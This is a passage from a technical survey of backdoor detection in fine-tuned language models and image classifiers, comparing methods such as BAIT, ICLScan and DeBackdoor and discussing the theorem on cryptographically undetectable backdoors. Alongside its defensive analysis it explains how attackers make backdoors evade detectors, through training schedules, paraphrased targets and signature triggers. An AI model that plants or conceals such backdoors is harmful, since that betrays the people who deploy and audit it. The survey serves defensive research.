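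Hasan and Hossain consider a defender who has downloaded a fine-tuned model (an existing model that somebody has trained further) from a public repository. The defender has no training data, no clean version of the model and no knowledge of the trigger. They also assume the defender has no access to the weights, although anyone who downloads a model has them.

Six open models, with 3 to 15 billion parameters, were fine-tuned on 2,000 examples. Of these, 1,600 were backdoor examples in eleven categories. They taught the model to answer requests such as "show my login credentials" or "delete all files" with the name of an attack, which stood in for real harm. A keyword check looked for that name. For comparison, each of the 20 starting prompts was also sent ten times with nothing fed back. The table shows how many of the 20 prompts set off the keyword check.

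| Model | Backdoored, loop | Backdoored, same prompt repeated | Clean, loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0 (3B) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2 (3B) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral (7B) | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen-3 (8B) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 (12B) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The loop succeeded for 23 of 120 combinations of prompt and model (19.2%), while repetition succeeded for one, with the prompt "I lost my credentials can you help", which is close to the planted requests. Since one successful prompt is enough to flag a model, Hasan and Hossain count five of the six backdoored models as detected.

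By the same rule, the loop also flagged one of the six clean models. The reported false alarm rate of 0.17% is per query, so a defender who judges whole models should instead compare the detection rate of five in six with the false alarm rate of one in six.

The detection on Llama-3.2 is doubtful. Both false alarms came from the clean version of this model and fell into the "surveillance" category, in one case because the model mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition. The only detection on the backdoored version fell into the same category and came from the prompt "What is AI?", so it may have been the same mistake.

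Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and removed both false alarms, with at most 80 queries per model instead of 200. Hasan and Hossain derived this cut-off from the same results, so it needs testing on other models.

Five of the eleven attack categories never appeared on any model. The loop also found nothing on Gemma-3. Hasan and Hossain did not send that model the planted requests to check that its backdoor worked, so the loop may have missed a working backdoor, or there may have been none to find.

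Their explanation of why the loop works also suggests when it will fail. A model given its own answer as a prompt tends to write what a user would write next. In the fine-tuning data, 80% of user messages were backdoor requests, so the model eventually wrote one and then responded to it. One Mistral chain began with "What is Python?", repeated offers of help for several steps, asked for database credentials at step 8 and gave the malicious answer at step 9.

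Hasan and Hossain consider poisoning rates of 1% to 3% realistic but did not test them. Across all six models, the loop found 23 backdoor responses in 1,067 queries. If that rate fell in proportion to the share of poisoned examples, a 200-query test at 1% poisoning would have only about a 5% chance of finding the backdoor. This crude estimate suggests that the success on five models depends heavily on the extreme poisoning rate.

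The planted requests were also easy to guess. An inspector could probably have found most of these backdoors by asking each model once for login credentials. Meaningless trigger phrases and harmful output that the keyword list did not anticipate would be harder tests.

### BAIT: searching for the attacker's text

BAIT searches for the target text instead of the trigger. It relies on poisoned models learning to continue the target text once it has begun, even when the trigger is absent. For example, if the attacker plants 500 training answers that read "Click this link for more information" and only five clean answers begin with "Click this", the model learns that "link" almost always follows "Click this". Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability of each further target token, given the ones before it. With typical values for an attack that poisons 1% of the data, the bound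 is 0.78.

The defender therefore only has to guess the first token, and can try them all:

1. Add a candidate first token after each of 20 clean prompts, as the start of the answer.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts, and compute the entropy of the averages.
3. If the entropy is below 0.5, take the most probable token. If it is above 1, drop this candidate, because the prompts lead to different answers. In between, try the five most probable tokens and keep the one that makes the following token most predictable.
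4. Continue until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens.
5. Average the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get the Q-score, and flag the model if any candidate scores above 0.9.

The look-ahead in step 3 matters because probabilities averaged over 20 prompts are rough. In one model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 26% for "are" and 17% for "have", so a search that always took the most probable token chose the wrong one. But "kidnapped" had a 99% probability after "have", while the most probable continuation of "are" had only 17%. On two groups of ten models, the look-ahead raised the AUROC to 1.0, from 0.7 in one group and 0.8 in the other.

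BAIT needs token probabilities at every step, so it can't run on an interface that returns only text. It doesn't need them for the whole vocabulary, since it worked on OpenAI's interface, which returned only the 20 most probable tokens. The table shows its results on all 153 models.

| Models | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 8 billion parameters | 122 | Average AUROC 0.98 |
| Larger open models | 20 | AUROC 1.00 on each of four architectures |
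| Four other types of attack | 8 | Q-scores of 0.91 to 0.94 if backdoored, 0.23 to 0.57 if clean |
| OpenAI models fine-tuned with a backdoor | 3 | Q-scores above 0.99 |

Most of the backdoored models were made with the composite backdoor attack, which requires one trigger phrase in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and another in the user's message. A search for triggers would have to find both phrases, but BAIT works without either. It also recovered the exact target text for two of the three OpenAI models, which the defender can then examine.

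The scan averaged about 13 minutes per model for the first group and took longer for models with large vocabularies. With 20 prompts, the first step alone requires 640,000 queries for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 5.1 million for Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000.

BAIT mainly assumes that the attacker wants the model to produce roughly the same text every time. Shen and colleagues tested it against attacks that used 10 or 20 paraphrases of one target text. When the attacker poisoned 20% of the training data, BAIT detected both backdoored models. At 10%, the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, too low for BAIT to flag either model. Shen and colleagues consider these attacks less harmful because the triggers worked only about half the time, but that is often enough to spread propaganda or a malicious link.

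BAIT was also tested against an attacker who scatters pieces of the target through ordinary answers to break the link between its tokens. This evaded BAIT only when the attacker altered 40% of the training data, which cut the model's score on normal tasks by a third. Later papers report attacks that evade BAIT more easily. In *bi-GRPO* (2025), BAIT failed to flag a model whose harmful answers varied with the request, and in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), it missed backdoors triggered by the length of the prompt.

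### Planted examples and questioning by a second model

*ICLScan*, by Pang and colleagues (2025), tests whether a model picks up a new backdoor too easily. The defender writes a prompt of worked examples, most of them correct, but a small share contain an invented trigger followed by the kind of answer the attacker is thought to want. A backdoored model copies the triggered examples more readily than a clean model, which tends to follow the correct ones. Hasan and Hossain report that ICLScan achieved precision, recall and AUROC close to 1.000 with 10 to 20 queries per model. The defender has to know the type of target in advance, and the method can't detect backdoors whose harmful output keeps changing.

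Chain-of-Scrutiny, by Li and colleagues (2025), tests individual inputs by prompting the suspect model to reason step by step. It flags an input if the reasoning contradicts the answer, on the assumption that a trigger makes the model skip the reasoning. Hasan and Hossain report that it caught 79% to 95% of triggered inputs, but that its false alarm rate reached 60% on mathematical questions. The method also depends on the suspect model's ability to reason well.

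A defender can also use a trusted second model to question the suspect model. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the typical way to audit a deployed model through its outputs, and adds that some compromised models can be prompted to reveal that they were modified if the auditor words the question in the right way. It cites no detection rates, so there is little basis for comparing such audits with BAIT or ICLScan.

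An auditor model could classify whether an answer is harmful in context, which would avoid false alarms like the one about surveillance cameras. It could also send prompts on many subjects, which might expose a backdoor triggered by a topic or a person's name. But it has no special method for finding an arbitrary trigger phrase, and if the suspect model outputs that it has no backdoor, it may not have been trained to report one.

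### What access to the weights adds

Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models to test detection methods for defenders who have the weights and know which behaviour they are worried about. Their simplest method needs only the model's outputs. It takes a list of about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, adds each entry separately to about 150 prompts, and ranks the entries by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. The test favours the method because the experimenters put the trigger on the list, whereas a defender can't list every possible phrase.

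High-scoring tokens were often jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to misbehave without using its backdoor. In one Qwen model, 97% of the random tokens made it label harmful prompts as safe. Hughes and colleagues used the weights to measure how strongly an input interacts with the parameters behind a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Planted triggers weakened this interaction much more than most jailbreaks did, so access to the weights helps to distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary weakness. Even with this access, three gradient-based search methods never recovered a planted trigger.

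*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples and can be prompted to repeat them. Something similar happened in the output-to-input loops. The scanner takes candidate triggers from the leaked text instead of searching the whole vocabulary. With access to the weights, the defender can then check whether a candidate produces unusual patterns in the model's attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another. The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or target, but it assumes one fixed trigger phrase, as Hughes and colleagues point out.

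A defender who can fine-tune the suspect can also remove the backdoor. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) trains the model on extra data and then makes it unlearn that data, which reduced the ASR from over 90% to about 1% on three models. For detection, it trains a new backdoor into both the suspect and a clean baseline model. The suspect is probably backdoored if its loss starts lower than the baseline's, for much the same reason as in ICLScan.

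The only evidence for this detection test is a set of loss curves for one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with no detection or false alarm rate. The suspect model had also learned its backdoors from one part of the test data, and the new backdoor came from another part. The lower loss may partly reflect this similarity, which a defender facing an unknown attacker could not count on.

### Detection depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor

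Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, kept the trigger the same and changed only how intensively the model trained on it. They used RoBERTa, a smaller language model, to classify film reviews and hate speech, and compared three training schedules:

| Training | Examples poisoned | Learning rate | When it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the ASR reached 70% |
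| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the ASR reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

One study tested two detectors that use gradients to search for a trigger and one that classifies models by statistics of their weights. On a standard benchmark, these detectors caught 69% to 81% of backdoored models. The study then compared training intensities across two datasets, three types of trigger and the three detectors. In 12 of the 18 comparisons, both conservative and aggressive training made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did. In the worst case, the weight-based detector's accuracy on backdoored hate speech models fell from 100% to 0%.

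After conservative training, the search could still move towards the real trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, which was too high for the detector to flag it as a trigger. Aggressive training made the model respond only to the exact trigger, which left hardly any gradient nearby to guide the search. It also moved the weights far from those of the example models used to train the third detector.

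None of these detectors works from queries alone, but conservative training might also weaken BAIT. Suppose a trigger gives a ten-token target a total probability of 0.3. If every token is equally likely, each has a probability of 0.3^(1/10) ≈ 0.89, and the Q-score would probably be no higher than that, just under the threshold of 0.9. The attack could still succeed every time if the model always picks the most probable token. Shen and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 10% and the training from one to four passes, and BAIT still caught nearly every model. However, they did not test an attacker who stops training as soon as the backdoor works. A lower threshold would help against such an attacker but would risk more false alarms, since one clean Mistral model already scored above 0.9.

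## How many queries detection needs, and backdoors no query test can find

The query counts given so far, such as the rough estimates of 32 million for B3D and 18 million for AEVA on a ten-class model, are for particular methods, and a better method might need far fewer. In *What Response Marginals Miss* (October 2026), Hwang and Seok ask how many queries any method would need. They count only queries and allow the defender unlimited computation between them.

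The task is functional recovery, which means finding any trigger whose attack success rate (ASR), measured on images from classes other than the target, reaches a threshold τ. The defender knows the target label and chooses from a list of candidate triggers.

### The cost of random search

The simplest method is to draw L candidates at random, test each on r images and return any whose measured ASR reaches τ. Hwang and Seok prove that this succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

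L = ⌈(1/ρ) · ln(2/δ)⌉

r = ⌈(1/(2η²)) · ln(4L/δ)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and ln is the natural logarithm. The other symbols are:

- **δ**, the risk of failure that the defender accepts.
- **ρ**, the probability that a randomly drawn candidate works, meaning that its ASR is at least τ.
- **η**, the smallest allowed gap between τ and the ASR of any candidate. With τ = 80% and η = 0.1, every candidate must work on at least 90% of images or on at most 70%.

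The search can fail because none of the L candidates works, which has probability (1 − ρ)^L. It can also fail because a candidate's measured ASR falls on the wrong side of τ. The probability of this is at most 2e^(−2rη²) for one candidate, so the probability that it happens to at least one of the L candidates is at most 2Le^(−2rη²). The formulas keep the probability of each kind of failure below δ/2.

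For ρ = 0.001, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, L is 1,000 × ln 40, or 3,689 candidates after rounding up, and r is 50 × ln 295,120, or 630 images. The total is 3,689 × 630, or about 2.3 million queries. The table shows how this total changes with ρ and η.

| ρ | η | Candidates | Images for each | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 3,689 | 630 | 2.3 million |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 3,689 | 2,520 | 9.3 million |
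| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 3,688,880 | 976 | 3.6 billion |

The middle row is more realistic for a strict threshold. If τ is 95%, as in DeBackdoor, η can't exceed 0.05, because ASR can't exceed 100%.

These totals are enough for random search to succeed, but a defender could save many queries by dropping any candidate that fails on its first few dozen images. The defender can also reuse the same 630 images for every candidate, though that is still about twenty times as many as DeBackdoor needs. Not knowing the target label would add little to the totals, because the same queries show how often a candidate leads to each label.

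The main difficulty is ρ, because the number of queries grows almost in proportion to 1/ρ and the defender doesn't know its value. ρ depends on the attack and on how well the list of candidates fits that attack.

### Two families of models that look equally hard

Choosing each query based on the results of earlier ones can require far fewer queries than random search, but the reduction depends on the models. Hwang and Seok show this with two artificial families of models, FAST and SLOW. Each family has H possible backdoored models and H candidate triggers, and each model responds to exactly one of the triggers. The defender knows what every model in the family would output for every query, but not which model is the suspect. Every query applies a trigger to the same image and returns one of five labels, one of which is the target.

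Every ASR is the same in FAST and SLOW. For any trigger, the number of models that return each label is also the same in both families. For example, if eight models in FAST return label 1 for a trigger, so do eight in SLOW. The families differ only in which models return which wrong label.

With 24 possible models, the defender needs 4 queries for FAST and 7 for SLOW. If the service reports only whether the target label came back, the defender needs 23 for each family. The table shows how many models remain possible when the defender uses the best strategy in each case and gets the least helpful answers.

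| Queries made | FAST | SLOW | Either family, target label or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 23 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 22 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 21 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| 7 | – | 1 | 17 |
| 23 | – | – | 1 |

In FAST, each query after the first splits the remaining models evenly between two wrong labels, so each answer rules out half of them. In SLOW, the defender soon reaches a group of models that nearly always agree. Each further query separates only one model from the rest, so an unlucky defender has to rule them out one at a time.

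The gap between FAST and SLOW widens quickly with H, the number of possible models in the family. FAST needs log₂(2H/3) queries, while SLOW needs H/3 − 1 when H is at least 12. With about 1.57 million possible models, FAST takes 20 queries and SLOW takes 524,287. Even to succeed only half the time, a defender needs at least 262,143 queries for SLOW.

Hwang and Seok also built both families from real networks. They trained 168 ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, for families of 12, 24 and 48 models, with 4×4 patterns in the image corner as triggers. All 6,048 answers matched the design, so the calculated query counts hold exactly for these networks. For 48 models, they are 5, 15 and 47.

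Seeing which wrong label came back can therefore greatly reduce the number of queries needed, from 23 to 4 in the FAST family of 24. A defender who records only an ASR loses this information. No general formula can predict the number of queries from ASRs and label frequencies alone, since these are identical in FAST and SLOW.

A real defender may not be able to find a trigger in a handful of queries, because they don't know the target label and have no list of possible models or table of those models' answers. Hwang and Seok also trained their networks to return particular wrong labels for triggers that don't work, which an ordinary attacker has no reason to do. And because every model in both families is backdoored, the results show how many queries it takes to find a trigger in a model already known to have one, not how many it takes to tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

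### Wrong labels in an ordinary search

An additional experiment by Hwang and Seok is more realistic, though the defender still knows the target label. The search looks for a pattern of white pixels in an 8×8 region, using earlier answers to choose which pixel to add or remove next. Testing one pattern takes 96 queries, so the largest budget of 32,768 queries covers about 341 patterns. The table shows how often the search found a trigger with an ASR of at least 90% within that budget. Each figure covers five trials on each of 24 networks.

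| Attack | Told only whether the target label came back | Told the full label |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| GRASP | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| BELT+ | 0% | 0% |

Wrong labels made no consistent difference. Extra information can't make an ideal method do worse, since the method could ignore it, but this search wasn't able to use it. Hwang and Seok developed the search on the same networks, so they present the success rates as a description of those networks, not as an independent test.

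The differences between the rows matter more than those between the columns. GRASP and BELT+ train the network on correctly labelled inputs that contain altered versions of the trigger. GRASP adds noise to the trigger's pixels, and BELT+ leaves out one of the trigger's nine pixels. The network learns to respond to the planted trigger and little else, which lowers ρ without making the planted trigger much weaker. In the extreme case, only one of the 2⁶⁴ possible patterns in the 8×8 region would activate the backdoor, and random search would need about 7 × 10¹⁹ candidates.

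### A theorem about undetectable backdoors

An attacker can go further and make the search hopeless for any practical method. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove the following:

**If strongly unforgeable digital signatures exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable.**

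A digital signature is a string attached to a message. Anyone with the public key can check it, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. A signature scheme is "strongly unforgeable" if nobody without the secret key can produce a new valid signature in a feasible amount of time, even after seeing many valid ones.

To define black-box undetectability, let A be any efficient test that queries a model and outputs 1 if it flags the model. Let h be a model from the honest training procedure and h′ one from the attacker's. The backdoor is undetectable if

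| Pr[A flags h′] − Pr[A flags h] | ≤ ε(n)

where n is the security parameter, which sets the strength of the signature. The bound ε(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ or any other such power. In the terms used for other detectors, Pr[A flags h′] is the detection rate and Pr[A flags h] is the false alarm rate. A test that wrongly flags 1% of clean models would catch almost exactly 1% of these backdoored ones, and its AUROC would be about 0.5.

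The backdoored model gives the same answers as the original except on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a defender who found a single input on which the two models differ would have forged a signature. Neither having the clean model for comparison nor seeing every class probability helps.

A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing examples of triggered inputs doesn't help someone who lacks the key make new ones. This removes an advantage of input-level detection, because a defender who catches a triggered image learns that something is wrong but gets no trigger to reuse on other images.

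The theorem rests on several conditions:

- **One-way functions exist.** These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and they are enough to build the required signatures. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls this the minimal assumption.
- **The attacker supplies the finished model.** Slipping images into somebody else's training set is not enough.
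- **The defender is efficient.** The test's running time can grow only as a power of n. A defender who could try every possible input would find the backdoor, but even a small image has far too many variants.
- **The defender sees only inputs and outputs.** The theorem doesn't cover someone who reads the weights or measures how long an answer takes.
- **The input is long enough to hold a signature.** A photograph is, but a form with three short fields may not be.

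Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that in much simpler models, even a white-box defender, who has all the weights and the training data, can't detect the backdoor. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this result covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and that the original work included no test on a real architecture. A 2024 extension by Kalavasis and colleagues covers a broader class of networks and some language models. But it requires indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic tool that remains impractical, and even models without a backdoor must contain obfuscated circuits.

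### What the implementations tested

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) implemented the black-box version for image classifiers. They left the classifier unchanged and ran a signature check alongside it. The table shows the accuracy of their ResNet-18 models.

| Dataset | Clean model | Backdoored, no valid signature | Backdoored, valid signature |
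|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 92.29% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |

The attack therefore works on ordinary images, and the change to a triggered image is too small to see. Ngo and colleagues did not run B3D, AEVA or any other detector against it. They rely on the proof to show that the backdoor is undetectable.

Their version seems weaker than the theorem in one respect, because the signature covers a short text and the image's true label but not the rest of the image. Someone who captured a triggered image could apparently copy the altered pixel values onto other images, so this backdoor may be replicable.

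The backdoor also slows the model down. On ImageNet, processing a triggered image took up to 25.8 times as long as an ordinary prediction. Clean images probably take longer too, because the model has to check every image for a signature. A defender who knows how fast a ResNet-18 should be might notice the delay, although a vendor could hide it with better code or faster hardware.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) built one of the white-box versions with standard scientific Python libraries. Its classifiers are tiny, with at most 128 input values and one layer of random features. In the main experiment, the backdoored model was 68.8% accurate and the clean one 68.4%. The secret key changed 87% of predictions, and over 99% after one parameter was adjusted. A random substitute for the key changed about 49%,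 so this classifier's predictions are unstable even without the backdoor.

None of six statistical checks on the weights and outputs distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one. To test whether the checks could find a difference, Collins and colleagues compared two separately generated clean models, reasoning that a sufficiently powerful test should find some difference between them. None of the checks did, so by that reasoning they may be too weak for the first result to prove much. Running them on a model with a backdoor known to be detectable would have been more informative.

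Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their tests used fixed sets of inputs, whereas a real inspector could choose each query based on earlier answers. They also didn't examine whether the underlying mathematical problem is hard at such small sizes. They showed that the attack doesn't need special cryptographic software, but the claim that nobody can detect it still depends on the proof and its assumptions.

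### Why ordinary poisoning remains detectable

The theorem guarantees that an undetectable backdoor exists for every training procedure, but it does not cover backdoors that attackers plant in other ways. As DeBackdoor's results showed, a network that learns a patch from poisoned images usually responds to many other patches. This makes ρ large enough for a search to succeed, and the scores for partly correct triggers help guide the search.

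When a backdoor checks for a signature, one wrong bit makes the signature as useless as a random string, so the scores don't improve as the defender gets closer to a valid one. In the theorem's version, each image needs its own signature, so no fixed pattern works on all images. Searching with a template for patches, overlays or warps therefore can't find the trigger.

Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning probably doesn't meet their white-box definition of undetectability, because existing defences can pick up the traces it leaves. An attacker who can only post poisoned images online cannot add a signature check to the model and must rely on what the network learns from examples. The detection rates reported for B3D, AEVA and DeBackdoor still apply to such attacks.

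The theorem matters most to the customers black-box detectors are meant to serve. A bank that rents a model it can only query depends on a vendor who controls all the software, and a dishonest vendor can put the signature check in ordinary program code without changing the network. If a query test finds a working trigger, the bank has good evidence of a problem. A test that finds nothing gives some protection against careless or less capable attackers, but none against a vendor willing to use cryptography.

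### What a defender can still do

A defender who gets the weights and code can look for the signature check directly. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes this type of backdoor as easy to find by white-box inspection, because the checking logic remains explicit in the model. A customer with enough bargaining power may gain more by insisting on this access than by running any number of queries.

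**Averaging over noise.** A defender with only query access can try to disable a backdoor without detecting it, by adding random noise to several copies of each input and averaging the model's outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that two inputs closer together than the noise level σ get nearly the same averaged output, so a trigger that changes an input by much less than σ can no longer change the output much. This takes a small constant number of extra queries per input. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and the defender has to know roughly how large the trigger is. An attacker who knows σ can use a larger change, or add error-correcting codes so that the signature survives the noise.

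Simpler processing may be enough against a fragile implementation. Ngo and colleagues found that one wrong pixel stopped their backdoor from working, and they assume the attacker's image reaches the model unprocessed. Resizing or recompressing every image would probably disable their implementation, though error-correcting codes could again help the attacker.

**Training the model further** may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent. A customer who fine-tunes such a network would leave the backdoor intact, but might become suspicious when the training has no effect.

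**Verifying the training.** A provider can prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, since an attacker can plant the white-box backdoors by tampering with those alone. The customer can supply the random numbers, demand proof that the provider drew them properly, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The proof also helps only customers who know which algorithm to ask for, and many hire a provider because they lack that knowledge.

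The white-box backdoor that Collins and colleagues built adds the same secret change to every triggered input. If an attacker uses it often, keeping records of inputs might reveal the repeated change even though the model looks clean. They did not test this but suggest it as a question for further work.

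## Whether detectors generalise across attack families

The theorem on undetectable backdoors concerns an attacker who uses cryptography, but most attackers in this literature simply train a network on triggered images. A detector that finds one such attack may still miss another. Guo and colleagues warned in their 2021 overview that researchers build each defence against one kind of attack, and that it seldom works well when an attacker violates its assumptions. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2024) still described existing detectors as overly specialised. It names two that address different parts of the problem: MM-BD is designed to detect backdoors with any type of trigger, and UMD is designed to detect them whatever rule assigns labels to triggered images.

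### What an attacker can change

The table lists four ways a new attack can differ from those a detector was built for, and the assumptions each difference can break.

| What changes | Example | Assumptions that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger, within a familiar family | A 16×16 patch instead of a 4×4 one | The trigger is small (B3D, AEVA) |
| The attack family | A warp instead of a patch | A small mask and pattern describe the trigger (B3D); the trigger leaves a spike in adversarial perturbations (AEVA); it fits one of the defender's templates (DeBackdoor); it resembles the backdoors in the shadow models (MNTD) |
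| The labelling scheme | All-to-all instead of all-to-one | One pattern sends every image to the same class, and most classes are clean (B3D, AEVA) |
| The attacker's knowledge | Training against the detector's own score | The attacker takes no account of the detector (most methods) |

A detector can handle one of these changes and fail on another, so a claim that it "generalises" means little unless its developers say which change they tested.

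### New triggers from a familiar family

Detectors can mostly detect new triggers from an attack family they already handle, as long as the triggers are small. For instance, MNTD detected patches in shapes absent from its shadow models. Popovic and colleagues similarly tested DeBackdoor, AEVA and B3D on two newer patch-based attacks.

One of them, MMS-BD, is for an attacker who wants to fool several models, each in a different way. The attacker trains each model to respond to a patch in a different position, so a patch in one corner might fool one model and leave the others unaffected. All three detectors found these backdoors. Popovic and colleagues explain that this is because the patches are small, each model has a single target label, and none of the detectors depends on where the patch is. Although the attack is new, it breaks none of the assumptions in the table.

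The other attack, c-BaN, uses a network to generate many different patches, which can lead to different target labels. DeBackdoor detected the backdoored models regardless of how many triggers they had, while the other detectors tended to improve with more triggers. Popovic and colleagues suggest that a detector needs to find only one trigger, so having more of them makes detection easier.

This explanation fits DeBackdoor, which tests each class separately. It fits AEVA and B3D less well, because their outlier test should get worse as more classes are infected. Perhaps the c-BaN models had too few infected classes to make the test fail, but in that case the result can't be extended to models with many infected classes.

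### Warps and learned noise

The main evidence on whether detectors generalise across attack families comes from Popovic and colleagues, who compared AEVA, B3D and DeBackdoor on two attacks, WaNet and LIRA. WaNet's trigger is a warp of the image, while LIRA's is faint noise that a network generates for each image. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a version of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They tested both attacks in all-to-one and all-to-all versions, giving 12 combinations of attack, labelling scheme and dataset.

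DeBackdoor had an AUROC of 1.00 in all 12. On WaNet, AEVA performed close to chance, and B3D did better than chance only on MNIST, the simplest of the three datasets. Both did better on LIRA than on WaNet, but worse than DeBackdoor. Popovic and colleagues attribute the difference between LIRA and WaNet to fixed patterns that also activate the backdoors in LIRA models, which a search for one fixed trigger can find.

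The comparison is strong evidence that AEVA and B3D don't generalise from patches to warps. It is much weaker evidence that DeBackdoor does, because Popovic and colleagues gave DeBackdoor a template for warping. The template follows WaNet's method and covers the grid sizes that the WaNet paper suggests, so DeBackdoor only has to find the offsets. For LIRA, they had noticed that the noise is fainter than in other attacks, so they used the template for blended patterns with a tighter limit on the pattern's strength.

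Both tests therefore measure how well DeBackdoor finds a known type of trigger with unknown settings. DeBackdoor already covered the warp family, so only the particular trigger was new to it, whereas the whole family was new to AEVA and B3D. DeBackdoor still has some advantage, because a defender who learns of a new attack can write a template for it, and AEVA and B3D offer no easy way to use such knowledge. But a defender who hasn't heard of the attack can't assume that DeBackdoor will reach an AUROC of 1.00.

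DeBackdoor's detection of the backdoor triggered by rams in green meadows is better evidence of generalisation, because no template describes a meadow. But that result covers one dataset and one architecture, and it might differ if an attacker trained the model to respond only to the meadow.

### Filters and source-specific triggers

DeBackdoor's comparison with white-box methods tests a change of attack family separately from a change of labelling scheme. The table shows the share of backdoored CIFAR-10 models that each of three methods detected. False alarm rates never exceeded 5%. A filter trigger changes the colours of the whole image.

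| Labelling scheme | Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FreeEagle | DeBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | Patch | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| All-to-one | Blended | 70% | 73% | 90% |
| All-to-one | Filter | 13% | 85% | 100% |
| Source-specific | Patch | 7% | 71% | 88% |
| Source-specific | Blended | 2% | 72% | 97% |
| Source-specific | Filter | 2% | 74% | 100% |

Neural Cleanse's detection rate drops from 90% to 13% when a filter replaces the patch, because no small mask can imitate a change to every pixel. It drops to 7% when the trigger is still a patch but works on only one source class. The false alarm rate in that test was 5%, so Neural Cleanse was hardly better than flagging models at random. B3D was not part of this experiment, but it uses the same objective as Neural Cleanse, so it would probably fail on the same attacks.

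DeBackdoor's lead is large, but its reported false alarm rates may understate the overall rate a defender would face. On CIFAR-10 they were 4% in three of the six rows and 0% in the others. Each row appears to have its own search, suited to that trigger and labelling scheme. A defender who doesn't know which attack was used would have to run all six searches and flag the model if any of them succeeds. The overall false alarm rate would then be 4% if the same clean models were flagged each time, and up to 12% if different ones were. Adding a template for another attack family can raise it further.

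### A perfect AUROC without a common threshold

An AUROC of 1.00 means that every backdoored model in a test scored higher than every clean one. The defender still has to choose a threshold, and one that works for one attack may not work for another. DeBackdoor's score is its continuous attack success rate (cASR), and the next table gives the average cASR for the WaNet and LIRA tests.

| Search | Models | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | MNIST |
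|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp | Clean | 28.8% | 46.9% | 48.1% |
| Warp | WaNet, all-to-one | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Warp | WaNet, all-to-all | 97.8% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Faint noise | Clean | 15.8% | 10.2% | 16.0% |
| Faint noise | LIRA, all-to-one | 75.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| Faint noise | LIRA, all-to-all | 67.8% | 59.3% | 97.5% |

Popovic and colleagues used their standard threshold of 95% for WaNet and state that any value between 49% and 99% would have given perfect accuracy. This can only be true of the all-to-one models, because the all-to-all models on CIFAR-10 averaged 97.8% and a threshold of 99% would have missed some of them.

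The same 95% threshold misses many LIRA models. The all-to-one models on CIFAR-10 average 75.0%, so even if the others scored 0%, at most 75 ÷ 95, or 79%, of them could score 95% or more. The threshold therefore misses at least 21% of these models. By the same calculation, it misses at least 28% of the all-to-all LIRA models on CIFAR-10 and at least 37% of those on GTSRB. The true figures are probably much higher.

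A threshold of about 55% would separate the clean and backdoored averages in every column. However, the averages do not show how much individual models vary, and the threshold would fail for patches large enough to redraw an MNIST digit. DeBackdoor seems to need a separate threshold for each template, and perhaps for each dataset.

Another reason for doubt is that the clean models have the same average scores in the all-to-one and all-to-all tests, although the all-to-all search uses images from one source class at a time. Turning cats into dogs should be easier than turning every class into dogs, so clean models should score higher in the all-to-all search. The all-to-one averages may have been reused. If so, the real gap between clean and backdoored models is smaller than the table shows for all-to-all attacks. This matters more for LIRA than for WaNet, because LIRA's scores are lower and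 therefore closer to the clean averages.

### Attackers who know the detector

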